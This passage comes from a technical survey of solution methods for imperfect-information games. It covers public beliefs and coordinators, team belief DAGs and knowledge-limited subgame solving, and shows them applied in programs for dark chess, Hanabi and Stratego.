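Let $b$ be the coordinator's belief, $\gamma$ the prescriptions he issues, $o$ the new common information and $r_t$ the team's payoff at step $t$. The next belief $b'$ follows from Bayes' rule, and the value of a belief follows by backward induction:

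$$b' = F(b,\gamma,o), \qquad V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_t + V_{t+1}(b') \mid b,\gamma\,\bigr].$$

In the guessing game, the value at the last step is the highest probability that $b$ gives to any card. The coordinator chooses the prescription that maximises the average of this number. He never needs to randomise, since some deterministic choice always attains the maximum.

The second and third premises keep the belief update simple. If the shared memory could lose information, the coordinator could not update the old belief with each new observation. If private memories depended on the shared one, the state would need to include the entire shared memory, which grows at every step.

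### The cost of prescriptions

The work the coordinator saves depends on how much the players know in common. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis give an example in which two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. A strategy picks an action for each of the four combinations of bits a player might see, so each player has 16 strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator sees the shared bit, so a prescription only has to pick an action for each value of a player's private bit. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

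A prescription is just an action if the players share all their information, and the problem is then an ordinary single-agent one. If they share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing during play, and each prescription has to give an action for everything a player might have seen.

The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. Two Kuhn players who acted at the same time would have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of prescriptions. A single hold'em player with 1,326 possible hands and three actions has 3<sup>1326</sup> prescriptions, a 633-digit number. Some such growth is unavoidable. Sokota and colleagues note that finding even an approximately optimal team strategy is NEXP-complete in general, which rules out any polynomial-time method.

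Their experiments, published in 2021, show both the benefit and the cost. The first experiment compared six learning methods on six tiny team games, with nine settings for each method and results averaged over 32 runs. Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent, solved all six games when used as the coordinator. Of the other five methods, which did not use public beliefs, three solved four games, one solved three games, and one solved a single game.

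Sokota and colleagues then built a program called CAPI for larger games. At each public belief, a neural network proposes a limited number of prescription sets. The program scores each set by its expected immediate payoff plus the estimated value of the beliefs that may follow, then trains the network towards the best one. The network gives separate action probabilities for each piece of private information, which avoids listing every prescription. On two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions, CAPI found an optimal joint strategy in most runs. It could not handle a game as large as Hanabi. An earlier program, the Bayesian action decoder, played two-player Hanabi well, but its approximations prevented it from solving some very small games.

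### Rival players

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to players with different payoffs. Each player gets a coordinator, who sees only the common information and chooses prescriptions to serve that player's interests. Every Nash equilibrium between the players corresponds to one between the coordinators, and vice versa. The coordinators all have the same information, so it might be possible to solve their game by backward induction over public beliefs.

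This works if the public belief does not depend on the strategies played. Formally, any two strategy profiles that can both lead to the same common information must give the same probabilities for the state and for the players' private information. The update is then $b' = F(b,o)$, without the prescriptions. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each belief that is possible at the last step, solve a one-step game. Chance draws the state and the private information from the belief, and each player acts on what she sees. Record the players' equilibrium payoffs.
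2. Move back one step. Add to each player's immediate payoff the payoff recorded for the belief that will follow, and solve the new one-step games.
3. Repeat until the start of the game.

The result is a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means that a player uses the common information only through the current belief, and "perfect" means that the coordinators' strategies are in equilibrium from every point onwards. If players may randomise, every finite game that meets the condition has such an equilibrium. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues give the proof for two players, and it extends directly to more.

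Sharing with a delay of one step meets the condition. Each player acts on a fresh private observation, and then all players reveal what they saw and did, so no older private information remains that their actions could reveal. With a delay of two steps, the condition fails, because the current state depends on recent actions that are still private, and the probabilities of those actions depend on the strategies. The condition also holds if actions do not affect the state and do not enter the common information.

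Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues work through a two-round example with a one-step delay. The state is 0 or 1, with equal odds at first. Player 1 sees it, while player 2 gets a signal that is right two times in three. Each then chooses 0 or 1 and pays a cost, which she wants to keep low. The table gives player 1's cost first:

| State | Both choose 0 | 1 chooses 0, 2 chooses 1 | 1 chooses 1, 2 chooses 0 | Both choose 1 |
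|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The chance that the state will be 1 in the second round depends only on facts that both players learn after the first round. It is 3/4 if the state was 0 and they chose the same action, 1/2 if the state was 1 and they chose the same action, and 3/5 if they chose different actions. Their shared belief about the second-round state can therefore take only these three values, whatever strategies they use.

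In the second round, both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium at every belief. Player 2's cost is then 0, and player 1's expected cost is the probability that the state is 1. Adding these costs to the first-round costs gives a one-step game with an equilibrium in which each player chooses the opposite of what she sees. When player 1 sees a 0, for example, her expected cost over the two rounds is 0.70 if she chooses 1 and 0.98 if she chooses 0. The expected total cost in equilibrium is 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2.

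If a one-step game has several equilibria, the algorithm picks one for each belief and uses its payoffs in later calculations. All players must pick the same equilibrium. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) covers games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Under its assumptions, a game has exactly one common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, though it may have other Nash equilibria.

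### How signalling breaks the method

A player signals when her actions depend on her private information and so reveal part of it. Signalling is central to poker, where what a bet reveals depends on which cards players bet with. The next belief therefore depends on the players' strategies, but choosing those strategies requires knowing the values of the beliefs they lead to.

Secret changes of strategy cause a further problem. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, a bet by player 1 meant that she held the 4 with probability 3/4. If she secretly starts betting with every card, the other players will still believe this after a bet, but her coordinator will know that the true probability, given the public information, is 1/4. His best plan may depend on both numbers, so strategies based only on the shared belief may no longer be enough. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues say this is where their proof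 fails.

A team can avoid the problem by considering an imaginary game in which everybody sees all past prescriptions. This extra information cannot make the team's best result worse. Each member can work out the past prescriptions from the best plan for the imaginary game, so she can follow that plan without seeing them. This argument does not work for rivals. If they could see each other's prescriptions, they would notice any change and respond to it. In the real game they would not notice, so a change that does not benefit a player in the imaginary game may benefit her in the real one.

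*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) extends backward induction to games with signalling. It uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies beliefs as well as strategies. At every point, each player's strategy must be best for her given her beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. After an action that the equilibrium strategies rule out, players may believe anything the rules of the game allow.

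In this model, each player knows her own private state, and the private states are independent given the common information. Independence solves the problem of secret strategy changes, because a player who changes her strategy already knows her own state, and the change does not affect what she believes about the others. She only has to track what they believe about her, which is part of the shared belief. The model covers dice that players roll separately but not cards dealt from a single deck, so it excludes Kuhn poker.

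At each step, the algorithm must find a strategy and an update rule together. The strategy must be an equilibrium when everybody updates beliefs by that rule, and the update rule must match Bayes' rule applied to that strategy. Ouyang and colleagues compare the difficulty of each step to that of finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

They could not prove that a solution always exists, and their example of two players sharing a communication channel shows why. Each player can store one packet. If exactly one of them transmits, both earn a unit. If both transmit, the packets collide and both players keep them. A new packet arrives for each player with probability 1/2, and she pays two units if she has no room for it.

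Suppose that in the last round player 1 has a packet and believes that player 2 has one with probability 1/2. If player 2 thinks that player 1 has a packet with probability just under 2/3, both transmit whenever they can, and player 1 expects to earn zero. If player 2's estimate is exactly 2/3, she stays silent and player 1 earns one unit. A tiny change in player 1's earlier strategy could raise the estimate to 2/3, so player 1's payoff can jump, but the usual existence proofs require payoffs to change continuously.

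Every finite game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it may depend on more than the shared belief and the players' private states. Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that games in their model always have an equilibrium that depends only on these. They proved the conjecture for games in which actions do not affect the state and a player's private information does not matter to her own payoff. In the equilibrium they construct, nobody's actions depend on private information, so there is no signalling and the proof gives little support to the general conjecture.

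Restricting strategies to current beliefs can also exclude useful equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players may be able to sustain cooperation by punishing past betrayal. Past actions do not directly affect later payoffs, so a strategy based only on the payoff-relevant state cannot include such punishments.

### A team against an adversary

When a team has an opponent, it may need to randomise so that the opponent cannot predict its actions. It can do better if its members randomise together. In the three-player coin game described earlier, two players who match take the third player's chip. If players 1 and 2 form a team and toss a shared coin before each round, they always match each other. Player 3 matches them only half the time, so she loses half a chip per round on average, whatever she does. If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is an average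 gain of zero.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two solutions for such games. A team max-min equilibrium gives the best guarantee for a team whose members randomise independently. A team max-min equilibrium with correlation lets them draw a joint plan at random before the game. In the coin game, the first is worth zero to the team and the second is worth half a chip. Player 3 can also use the second value to work out the most she can guarantee herself against two players who cooperate, which an ordinary three-player equilibrium does not give her.

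Prior coordination can also hide the meaning of public messages. In an example by Carminati and colleagues, chance picks a bit that only player 1 sees, and she publicly announces 0 or 1. Her teammate, player 2, and their opponent, player 3, each guess the bit. The team wins a unit if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and loses one otherwise. Without a shared coin, the team can guarantee an average payoff of only −1/2. If the teammates share a coin flip hidden from player 3, they can agree that player 1 will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails. Player 2 then always knows the bit while player 3 can only guess, so the team breaks even on average.

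All players hear the same announcement, but only the team learns the bit from it, and the bit becomes common knowledge among its members. Player 3 learns nothing. A team's members may also have private observations in common, such as cards that both can see. Their coordinator should use everything that is common knowledge among them, not just what is public to all players.

Carminati and colleagues construct a belief game with one coordinator for each team. Neither coordinator sees the other's prescriptions. In the example, the team's coordinator chooses at random between prescribing the truth and prescribing a lie. He knows which he chose, so he can tell what the announcement means.

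A belief here is the set of histories still possible given the coordinator's own prescriptions and what his team knows in common. It contains no probabilities, so he can compute it without knowing how the adversary plays. The adversary's strategy affects only the expected payoffs, which an algorithm such as CFR takes into account as it runs. The method therefore avoids the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs that signalling creates.

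The belief game is equivalent to the original one because each deterministic plan for a team corresponds to exactly one deterministic strategy for its coordinator. To turn a plan into a strategy, the coordinator prescribes the actions in the plan. A strategy also defines a plan, because the beliefs the coordinator can reach under it never share an information set, so no player receives conflicting instructions. Each coordinator has perfect recall, and the two have opposed interests, so any method for two-player zero-sum games can solve the belief game.

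### Beliefs inside team public states

Carminati and colleagues work out what a team knows in common by drawing a graph of histories. They join two histories of the same length if some team member's information set contains both of them or continuations of both. Because continuations count, if player 1 can tell two histories apart but player 2 will later have to act without being able to, the coordinator has to treat them as indistinguishable. The connected components of the graph are the team public states. A team-public-information game is one in which the coordinator distinguishes histories only by these states.

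The coordinator's prescriptions can allow a finer division. Suppose players 1 and 2 are teammates in the earlier number game, where a chain of information sets links all the numbers from 1 to 100 and player 1 cannot tell 50 from 51. They take turns acting publicly for several rounds. At first, the whole chain is one team public state. The coordinator tells player 1 to bet if the number is 50 or 51 and to check otherwise, and she checks.

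The team public state still contains all 100 numbers, because the rules would have allowed her to check with 50 or 51. But the team knows that she followed the prescription, so only 1 to 49 and 52 to 100 remain possible. No information set connects these two parts any longer, so it is now common knowledge between the teammates which part contains the number. The coordinator's belief therefore covers only one of the two parts.

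Such a belief always lies inside a single team public state. Ruling out histories removes points from the graph and may cut connections, but it never adds connections, so any histories that remain connected were already connected in the full graph.

The finer division can greatly reduce the number of prescriptions a coordinator must consider. In the number game, player 2 can tell 25 cases apart in each part. If she has two actions, a coordinator who treats the two parts as one belief must consider 2<sup>50</sup> prescriptions, about 10<sup>15</sup>. With a separate belief for each part, he must consider 2<sup>25</sup> per part, or about 67 million in total.

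### The team belief DAG

The belief game can still be very large, because its tree repeats the same belief each time the coordinator can reach it by a different route. What can happen next depends only on the set of possible histories, so one can merge these copies into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way steps without loops. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) proposed this representation, and Carminati and colleagues give an algorithm that builds it without first constructing the belief game. A version of CFR runs directly on the graph, and each round takes time proportional to the number of edges.

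The size depends on the information complexity $k$. To compute it, take each member's most recent information sets at all the histories in a team public state, count the different ones, and find the largest such count in the game. Let $b$ be the largest number of branches at any point, $d$ the length of the longest history and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of histories in the original game. Carminati and colleagues prove these bounds:

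| Representation | Worst-case size |
|---|---|
| Belief game | $b^{d(2k+1)}$ histories |
| Team belief DAG | $\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert\,(b+1)^{k+1}$ edges for each team |
| Team belief DAG, if each team remembers its own actions | of the order of $3^k\,\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert\log\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$, where $\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert$ is the number of actions |

The last bound comes from replacing each choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices.

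Suppose players 1 and 2 form a team in three-player Kuhn poker. Each has four possible cards, so $k$ is at most 8, and the longest history has six moves, including the deal. Even with only two branches at every point, the bound for the belief game would be 2<sup>102</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The bound for the DAG is 3<sup>8</sup> times the 601 histories, or about 4 million. Actual sizes may be much smaller than these worst cases, but Carminati and colleagues construct games whose belief games have at least $b^{2k(d-4)}$ histories.

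Earlier methods for correlated team play kept a list of joint plans and repeatedly solved a hard optimisation problem to add another. Zhang and colleagues improved on the best previous results in experiments on many benchmark team games. Carminati and colleagues found that the DAG is much faster when the information complexity is low. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, however, $k$ can be as high as 2,652, and 3<sup>2652</sup> has more than 1,200 digits. If the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about computation, is true, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in $k$ for all games.

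### What each method computes

These methods differ in the kinds of solution they find and the kinds of agreement they require. None lets players communicate during play except through the actions and information sharing that the game's rules provide.

| Method | Solution | What the players must agree on or share |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for a team without an adversary | the best joint strategy | a plan that they agree on before play |
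| One coordinator per rival, with beliefs that do not depend on strategies | common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium | the same expectation about which equilibrium they are playing |
| The method of Ouyang and colleagues | perfect Bayesian equilibrium based on common information | the same expected equilibrium and the same rule for updating beliefs |
| Belief game or team belief DAG | team max-min equilibrium with correlation | a joint plan that each team draws at random before play and keeps secret from the other team |

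Teammates who cannot share a random draw can only aim for the team max-min equilibrium without correlation, which the belief game does not compute. With a single opponent, finding the equilibrium is NP-complete with or without correlation. With two teams, Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the uncorrelated kind is complete for the complexity class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>. This class contains Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, the class for the correlated kind, and researchers believe it is strictly larger. Sharing a random draw can thus improve what a team can guarantee and make its best strategy easier to compute.

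## When the common-knowledge set is too large to use

The methods so far begin with all the histories in a public state or a common-knowledge set. A program can sometimes work with an enormous set without listing it, but only if the game has a convenient structure.

### Two sets of about 10<sup>18</sup>

The roughly 1.6 million possible deals in two-player Texas hold'em fit easily in a computer's memory. With six players, the number of deals is

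$$1326 \times 1225 \times 1128 \times 1035 \times 946 \times 861 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{18}.$$

The 7,956 reach weights, 1,326 for each player, describe the whole joint belief, so a program does not have to go through all those deals, which it could not do during a hand. Zhang and Sandholm add that with shortcuts like those of Johanson and colleagues, the amount of computation depends on the number of hands one player can hold, not the number of deals. They say that Pluribus would not have been feasible otherwise.

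Dark chess, also known as Fog of War chess, produces sets of a similar size, and poker's shortcuts do not work there. Suppose all the pawns are locked face to face in the middle of the board and both sides shuffle their other pieces behind them, out of the opponent's sight. Each side has 24 squares on its first three ranks. One bishop can stand on any of 12 light squares and the other on any of 12 dark squares. The king, queen, knights and rooks share the remaining 22. That gives

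$$12 \times 12 \times \frac{22 \cdot 21 \cdot 20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18 \cdot 17}{2^2} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{9}$$

arrangements, where the division by four reflects that swapping the two knights or the two rooks changes nothing. One player's information set can therefore contain about two billion positions. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two sides' arrangements, almost 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. In practice, players try to find out where the opponent's pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games between programs, the average number of possible positions was only 17,264.

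The common-knowledge set also includes positions that have little to do with each other. In one position, after two moves by each side, White has brought out both knights and Black has advanced two pawns. In another, White has moved one knight and a pawn, and Black's queen is already on the edge of the board. Zhang and Sandholm found by computer search that the shortest chain between these positions has nine steps. So in the first position, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on for eight levels, that the second is not the true position, but this fails at the ninth level. A method that needs the full common-knowledge set would therefore have to consider the second position when analysing the first.

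### How hard it is to find the histories

Before a program can solve a subgame, it has to know which histories the subgame starts from. Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues (2023), in *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games*, study how much work this takes. They assume that the strategies are known and that the program receives a sequence of public observations. They distinguish five tasks:

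- decide whether any history fits the observations
- construct one such history
- draw one at random with the right probability
- count them
- list them all

Search programs need to list the histories or sample from them. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the observation sequence.

Even constructing a single history can be intractable. In an example by Solinas and colleagues, player 1 secretly sets *m* switches to on or off. Each later step publicly reveals a random true statement about three of them, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Constructing a history that fits requires finding settings that make all the statements true. This is the satisfiability problem, which has no efficient solution method unless P = NP. Trying all 2<sup>*m*</sup> settings is practical only when *m* is small. Finding a history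 that fits one player's own observations is just as hard in general.

Listing all the histories is efficient exactly when the public tree is sparse, meaning that the number of histories in a public state grows at most polynomially with the number of observations. The program can then extend the histories one step at a time and discard those that contradict the latest observation. In poker, the number of possible deals grows polynomially with the size of the deck if each player gets two cards, but exponentially with *k* if each player gets *k* cards. Even sparse games can be too large in practice. With a full deck, a public state in the card game Oh Hell can contain more than 10<sup>61</sup> histories.

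For trick-taking games like Oh Hell, Solinas and colleagues found a way to sample histories without listing them all. A player must have been dealt any card she plays, and a player who fails to follow suit has no cards of that suit left. A standard network-flow algorithm quickly finds one deal that agrees with these facts. The program then takes a random walk through the possible deals by exchanging cards between hands. It accepts or rejects each exchange according to the reach probabilities, so in the long run it visits every deal with the right frequency. In a three-player test with 544,320 possible histories, 8,000 steps and 400 samples were enough for a good estimate of the public belief state's value. No one has yet proved how quickly the walk converges in general.

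These results concern public states. With common-knowledge sets, a program must also decide whether a chain of information sets connects two histories. Zhang and Sandholm say it is unclear whether a program can do this efficiently in dark chess, and that it may have to list the entire set in the worst case.

### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm proposed knowledge-limited subgame solving, which leaves out the distant histories. Simply deleting these histories would not work, because they can determine how people should play nearby, as the electronic mail game shows. The method therefore first fixes most of the resolver's strategy, so that changes in her play cannot affect the distant histories.

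Suppose that the resolver is player 1 in a two-player zero-sum game, that she has a blueprint, and that play has reached her information set *I*. The simplest version of the method works like this:

1. Player 1 may change her strategy only at *I* and at what follows it. Everywhere else she keeps to the blueprint.
2. The program finds all of player 2's information sets that share a history with *I*. Together they make up the order-2 knowledge set. At his other information sets, player 2 faces the same strategy as before, so his best response does not change. The program prunes everything outside the order-2 set.
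3. Some histories in the order-2 set lie outside *I*. Player 1 knows that they are false, but player 2 may not. Her strategy there is frozen, so the payoffs depend only on what player 2 does. The program calculates them from the blueprint, adds them to the payoffs for his actions, and then removes these histories too.
4. Only the histories that start in *I* remain. The program solves the resulting game with one of the usual gadgets, such as max-margin solving.

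Zhang and Sandholm illustrate the saving with *N*-matching pennies, which adds payoffs to the earlier number game. The players receive their clues about the number *n*, which is between 1 and *N*, and then simultaneously choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, player 2 pays player 1 *n* units. If both choose tails, he pays *N* − *n*. Otherwise he pays nothing. Right after the number is drawn, each information set contains at most two histories, but the common-knowledge set contains all *N*, so its subgame is the whole game except for the root.

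Take *N* = 100 and suppose the number is 40. Player 1 knows that it is 40 or 41. Player 2's information sets that contain these numbers are {39, 40} and {41, 42}, so the program considers four numbers and prunes the other 96. Suppose also that player 1's blueprint always chooses heads half the time, and let *h* be her new probability of heads at {40, 41}. Player 2 then pays these amounts on average:

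| Player 2's information set | If he chooses heads | If he chooses tails | His lowest payment under the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| {39, 40} | ½ (19.5 + 40*h*) | ½ (30.5 + 60(1 − *h*)) | 19.75 |
| {41, 42} | ½ (41*h* + 21) | ½ (59(1 − *h*) + 29) | 20.75 |

The fixed payoffs are 19.5 and 30.5 for *n* = 39, and 21 and 29 for *n* = 42. Max-margin solving sets *h* to about 0.67, which raises player 2's lowest payment by at least 3.4 units at both information sets.

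### Why the corrections can do harm

This would be an improvement if player 1 changed her strategy only at {40, 41}, but she also resolves at any other information set she reaches. If she knows that the number is 38 or 39, she does the same calculation and chooses heads with probability 0.71.

Player 2's information set {39, 40} overlaps with both of hers. The calculation for each of her sets assumed that she would still choose heads half the time at the other. Either change would have helped her on its own, but if she makes both, player 2 can choose tails and pay only 18.6 units on average, less than the 19.75 he had to pay under the blueprint.

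The damage can be much worse. In a counterexample from Zhang and Sandholm, chance picks a number from 1 to *N*, which only player 1 sees. Each player then chooses heads or tails, and player 2 wins one unit if they match and loses one if they don't. Suppose *N* is 100 and, under the blueprint, player 1 chooses heads 52% of the time for every number. Player 2 can then win 0.04 units per round on average by always choosing heads.

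When player 1 re-solves, she changes her strategy only for the number she has seen. Switching to tails for that number lowers her overall frequency of heads from 52% to 51.48%, which is closer to the ideal 50%, so she switches. She would do the same for any other number, so her actual strategy is to choose tails every time, and player 2 can win every round. This raises exploitability from 0.04 to 1. In general, exploitability rises by a factor of *N*/4, so no fixed limit on the increase holds for all games.

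The harm here comes from optimising one information set at a time while treating the rest of the strategy as fixed. Long chains do not cause it, since player 2's single information set contains all 100 numbers and the order-2 set therefore already includes everything.

### Three ways to restore safety

One remedy is to update the blueprint after each subgame is solved, so that later solutions account for earlier changes. In the counterexample, player 1 would switch to tails for the first three numbers that came up, bringing the overall frequency of heads down to 50.44%. For the fourth, choosing heads 8% of the time would make it exactly 50%, and she would need no further correction. Zhang and Sandholm prove that this procedure never increases exploitability. However, player 1 must keep playing the blueprint for the rest of the current game and use the new solution only in later games. If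 she used it at once, the current play would again determine which part of her strategy she corrected, and she would be back to choosing tails every time. She also has to store every subgame she has solved, which is practical only if the same situations keep coming up.

Another remedy is to limit where player 1 resolves. Two of her information sets conflict if one of player 2's information sets overlaps with both. Suppose player 1 chooses in advance a collection of information sets, no two of which conflict, and resolves only at those. The collection must also include every earlier information set of hers that leads to one in the collection. If her blueprint was within some distance of equilibrium, her new strategy is within the same distance.

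She can choose among several such collections at random before the game. If she can colour her information sets with *c* colours so that no two conflicting sets share a colour, she can safely resolve at each set with probability 1/*c*. In *N*-matching pennies, only neighbouring information sets conflict, so two colours are enough and she can resolve half the time. In the counterexample, all 100 information sets conflict with one another, so she can resolve only 1% of the time.

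The last result applies to resolving everywhere, but it requires an exact equilibrium as the blueprint and gives a weaker guarantee. An affine equilibrium strategy is a weighted combination of equilibrium strategies $x_1, \ldots, x_m$:

$$x = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ may be negative. For example, suppose a player's equilibrium strategies can choose some action with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Weights of 3/2 on the upper end and −1/2 on the lower end give 9/8 − 1/8 = 1. Always choosing the action is then an affine equilibrium strategy, though not an ordinary one.

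If the opponent uses an equilibrium strategy, each $x_j$ earns exactly the value of the game against it, and so does $x$, because payoffs are linear in the strategy. An opponent can exploit $x$ only by leaving equilibrium, which may make him exploitable too. This result can fail when the blueprint is only close to equilibrium. In the counterexample, the blueprint is nearly optimal, but resolving everywhere turns it into a strategy that loses every round.

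The arguments for limiting where to resolve and for affine equilibrium hold for the order-1 version described here and, with different proofs, for full common-knowledge solving. They do not cover the versions in between, in which the program also recalculates the player's strategy at information sets she can no longer reach.

### Tests on small games

Zhang and Sandholm tested the method without any of these safeguards. They made the blueprints weak on purpose by forcing the player to spread a quarter of her probability evenly over all actions, or to bet or fold too often. Such systematic errors should encourage overcorrection. They then resolved at every information set. The payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

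| Game | Exploitability of the blueprint | After resolving |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided dice | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Dark hex on a 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Four-card Goofspiel, fixed order | 0.17 | 0 |
| 100-matching pennies | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability fell in nine of the ten games and variants tested, but rose more than sevenfold in 100-matching pennies. When the blueprint was an exact equilibrium, resolving did no harm in any game.

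The results suggest that severe overcorrection is uncommon in ordinary games. They are weaker evidence about how much pruning helps, because most of the test games have short chains. In liar's dice, for example, the order-2 set is already the full common-knowledge set.

### Obscuro and the unfrozen variant

Zhang and Sandholm also used the method in a dark chess program, which lost 9–1 to the top-rated human player in 2021. Its successor, Obscuro, appeared in 2025, and they published a revised account of it in March 2026.

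Obscuro's main change is in how it treats histories that the resolver knows to be false but the opponent may not. Suppose White captures with a bishop that nothing defends. Black cannot see White's queen and must consider that it might be protecting the bishop, in which case Black could lose a queen by recapturing with it. White knows where her own queen is, so the position with the protected bishop lies outside her information set. But whether her bluff works depends on how she would have played in that position. The earlier program froze her strategy there, while Obscuro optimises it together with the rest of her strategy. Zhang and Sandholm call this method knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving.

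On each turn, Obscuro does the following:

1. It updates its list of all positions that fit its observations. If its saved search tree contains too few of them, it adds a random sample to bring the number to 256 if possible.
2. It combines these positions with the tree from its previous move and deletes everything outside the order-2 set. For newly added positions, it assumes that the opponent knows the exact position.
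3. It runs a version of CFR while expanding the tree, and values the positions at the edge with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess.
4. It chooses among at most three moves with high probability in the resulting strategy.

Unfreezing suits Obscuro, which has no blueprint for the whole game, only the strategy from its previous search. That strategy is often poor deep in the tree, so there is little reason to preserve it. Keeping the extra positions in the tree also lets Obscuro plan longer bluffs.

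Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program and beat the top-ranked human 16–4. It scored 58.0% in 1,000 games against a version of itself with freezing restored. This last match best measures what unfreezing adds, because Obscuro differs from the 2021 program in several other ways. Limiting the randomness of its moves made a larger difference. Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version without this limit.

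Winning matches does not show that the method is safe. Obscuro treats the order-2 set as if it were the whole common-knowledge set, and Zhang and Sandholm state that the unfrozen variant has no worst-case guarantee. Unfreezing would help in the matching-pennies counterexample, since the resolver could adjust all 100 probabilities together, but in a game with longer chains she would still ignore player 2's reasons to play differently at more distant histories. Dark chess is also far too large to measure how much a perfectly prepared opponent could win against Obscuro.

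Weiming Liu and colleagues proposed a safe version of knowledge-limited solving in 2023. As Zhang and Sandholm describe it, the new strategy must do at least as well as the blueprint against every opponent strategy. They argue this keeps the player too close to a bad blueprint. It also removes the positions that Obscuro needs for long bluffs.

### Search as a single learning step

A program can use its search time to improve its strategy by one step instead of solving a smaller game. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) starts with a learning algorithm that repeatedly updates a strategy for the whole game. A search method is update-equivalent to the algorithm if, for any blueprint and any information set, it gives each action the same probability as the algorithm's next strategy does. The search therefore performs the next update,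 but only at the information set the player has reached.

The learning algorithm must produce good strategies at its latest step. This excludes standard CFR, which guarantees only a good average over all steps. The basic search then works as follows:

1. Draw histories from the player's information set, with the probabilities implied by the current strategies.
2. For each history and each available action, play out the rest of the game with the current strategies and record the payoff.
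3. Average the payoffs to estimate the value $q(a)$ of each action $a$.
4. Update the action probabilities and choose an action.

The program needs a belief only about the histories in the player's own information set, not about the rest of the public state. It also does not have to calculate what she would do if she held different private information, so large common-knowledge sets do not increase the computation in the same way.

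How far the probabilities should move is a delicate question. If the player always switched to the action with the highest value, she could overcorrect at many information sets at once, as in the matching-pennies example. Mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, makes smaller changes:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the old probability and $\eta$ is the step size. If two equally likely actions have values of 1 and 0, a step size of 1 raises the probability of the better action to 73%, and a step size of 0.1 raises it to only 52.5%.

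In games where all players have the same payoff, Sokota and colleagues prove that this update never lowers the expected payoff if the step is small enough and the old strategy gives every action a positive probability. This holds even when all information sets are updated simultaneously. As the number of sampled playouts grows, the search approaches the exact update and so inherits this property.

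In standard two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the search averaged 24.62 and took about two seconds per move. The best method based on public beliefs had the same score but took 180 seconds. In a harder version with seven cards per hand, the search scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for a method that needed 310 seconds. Gains of a few hundredths matter at this level because most games already end close to the maximum.

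With opposed players, mirror descent can go around in circles, even in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues therefore use magnetic mirror descent, which also pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference strategy $\rho$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \left[\pi(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)}\, \rho(a)^{\eta\alpha}\right]^{1/(1+\eta\alpha)}.$$

$\alpha$ controls the strength of the pull. In the example with two actions, with even odds as the reference and both $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set to 1, the better action gets 62% instead of 73%. The evidence that this works in two-player zero-sum games is experimental. When applied to a player who moved at random, the search reduced estimated exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 74 to 50 in a small version of dark hex and from 78 to 50 in a form of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. The estimates came from trained opponents, so the true figures may be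 higher.

### Stratego and the largest game searched

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Each player has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, and Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* puts the number of pairs at over 10<sup>66</sup>. Before the first move, the common-knowledge set contains every pair.

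In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses update-equivalent search. They first presented it in November 2025 under the title *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. One neural network learned to move by playing against itself, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces and plays 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the first network's move probabilities.

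Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. The result is better evidence of robustness than a short match against an unprepared opponent, but it does not bound exploitability.

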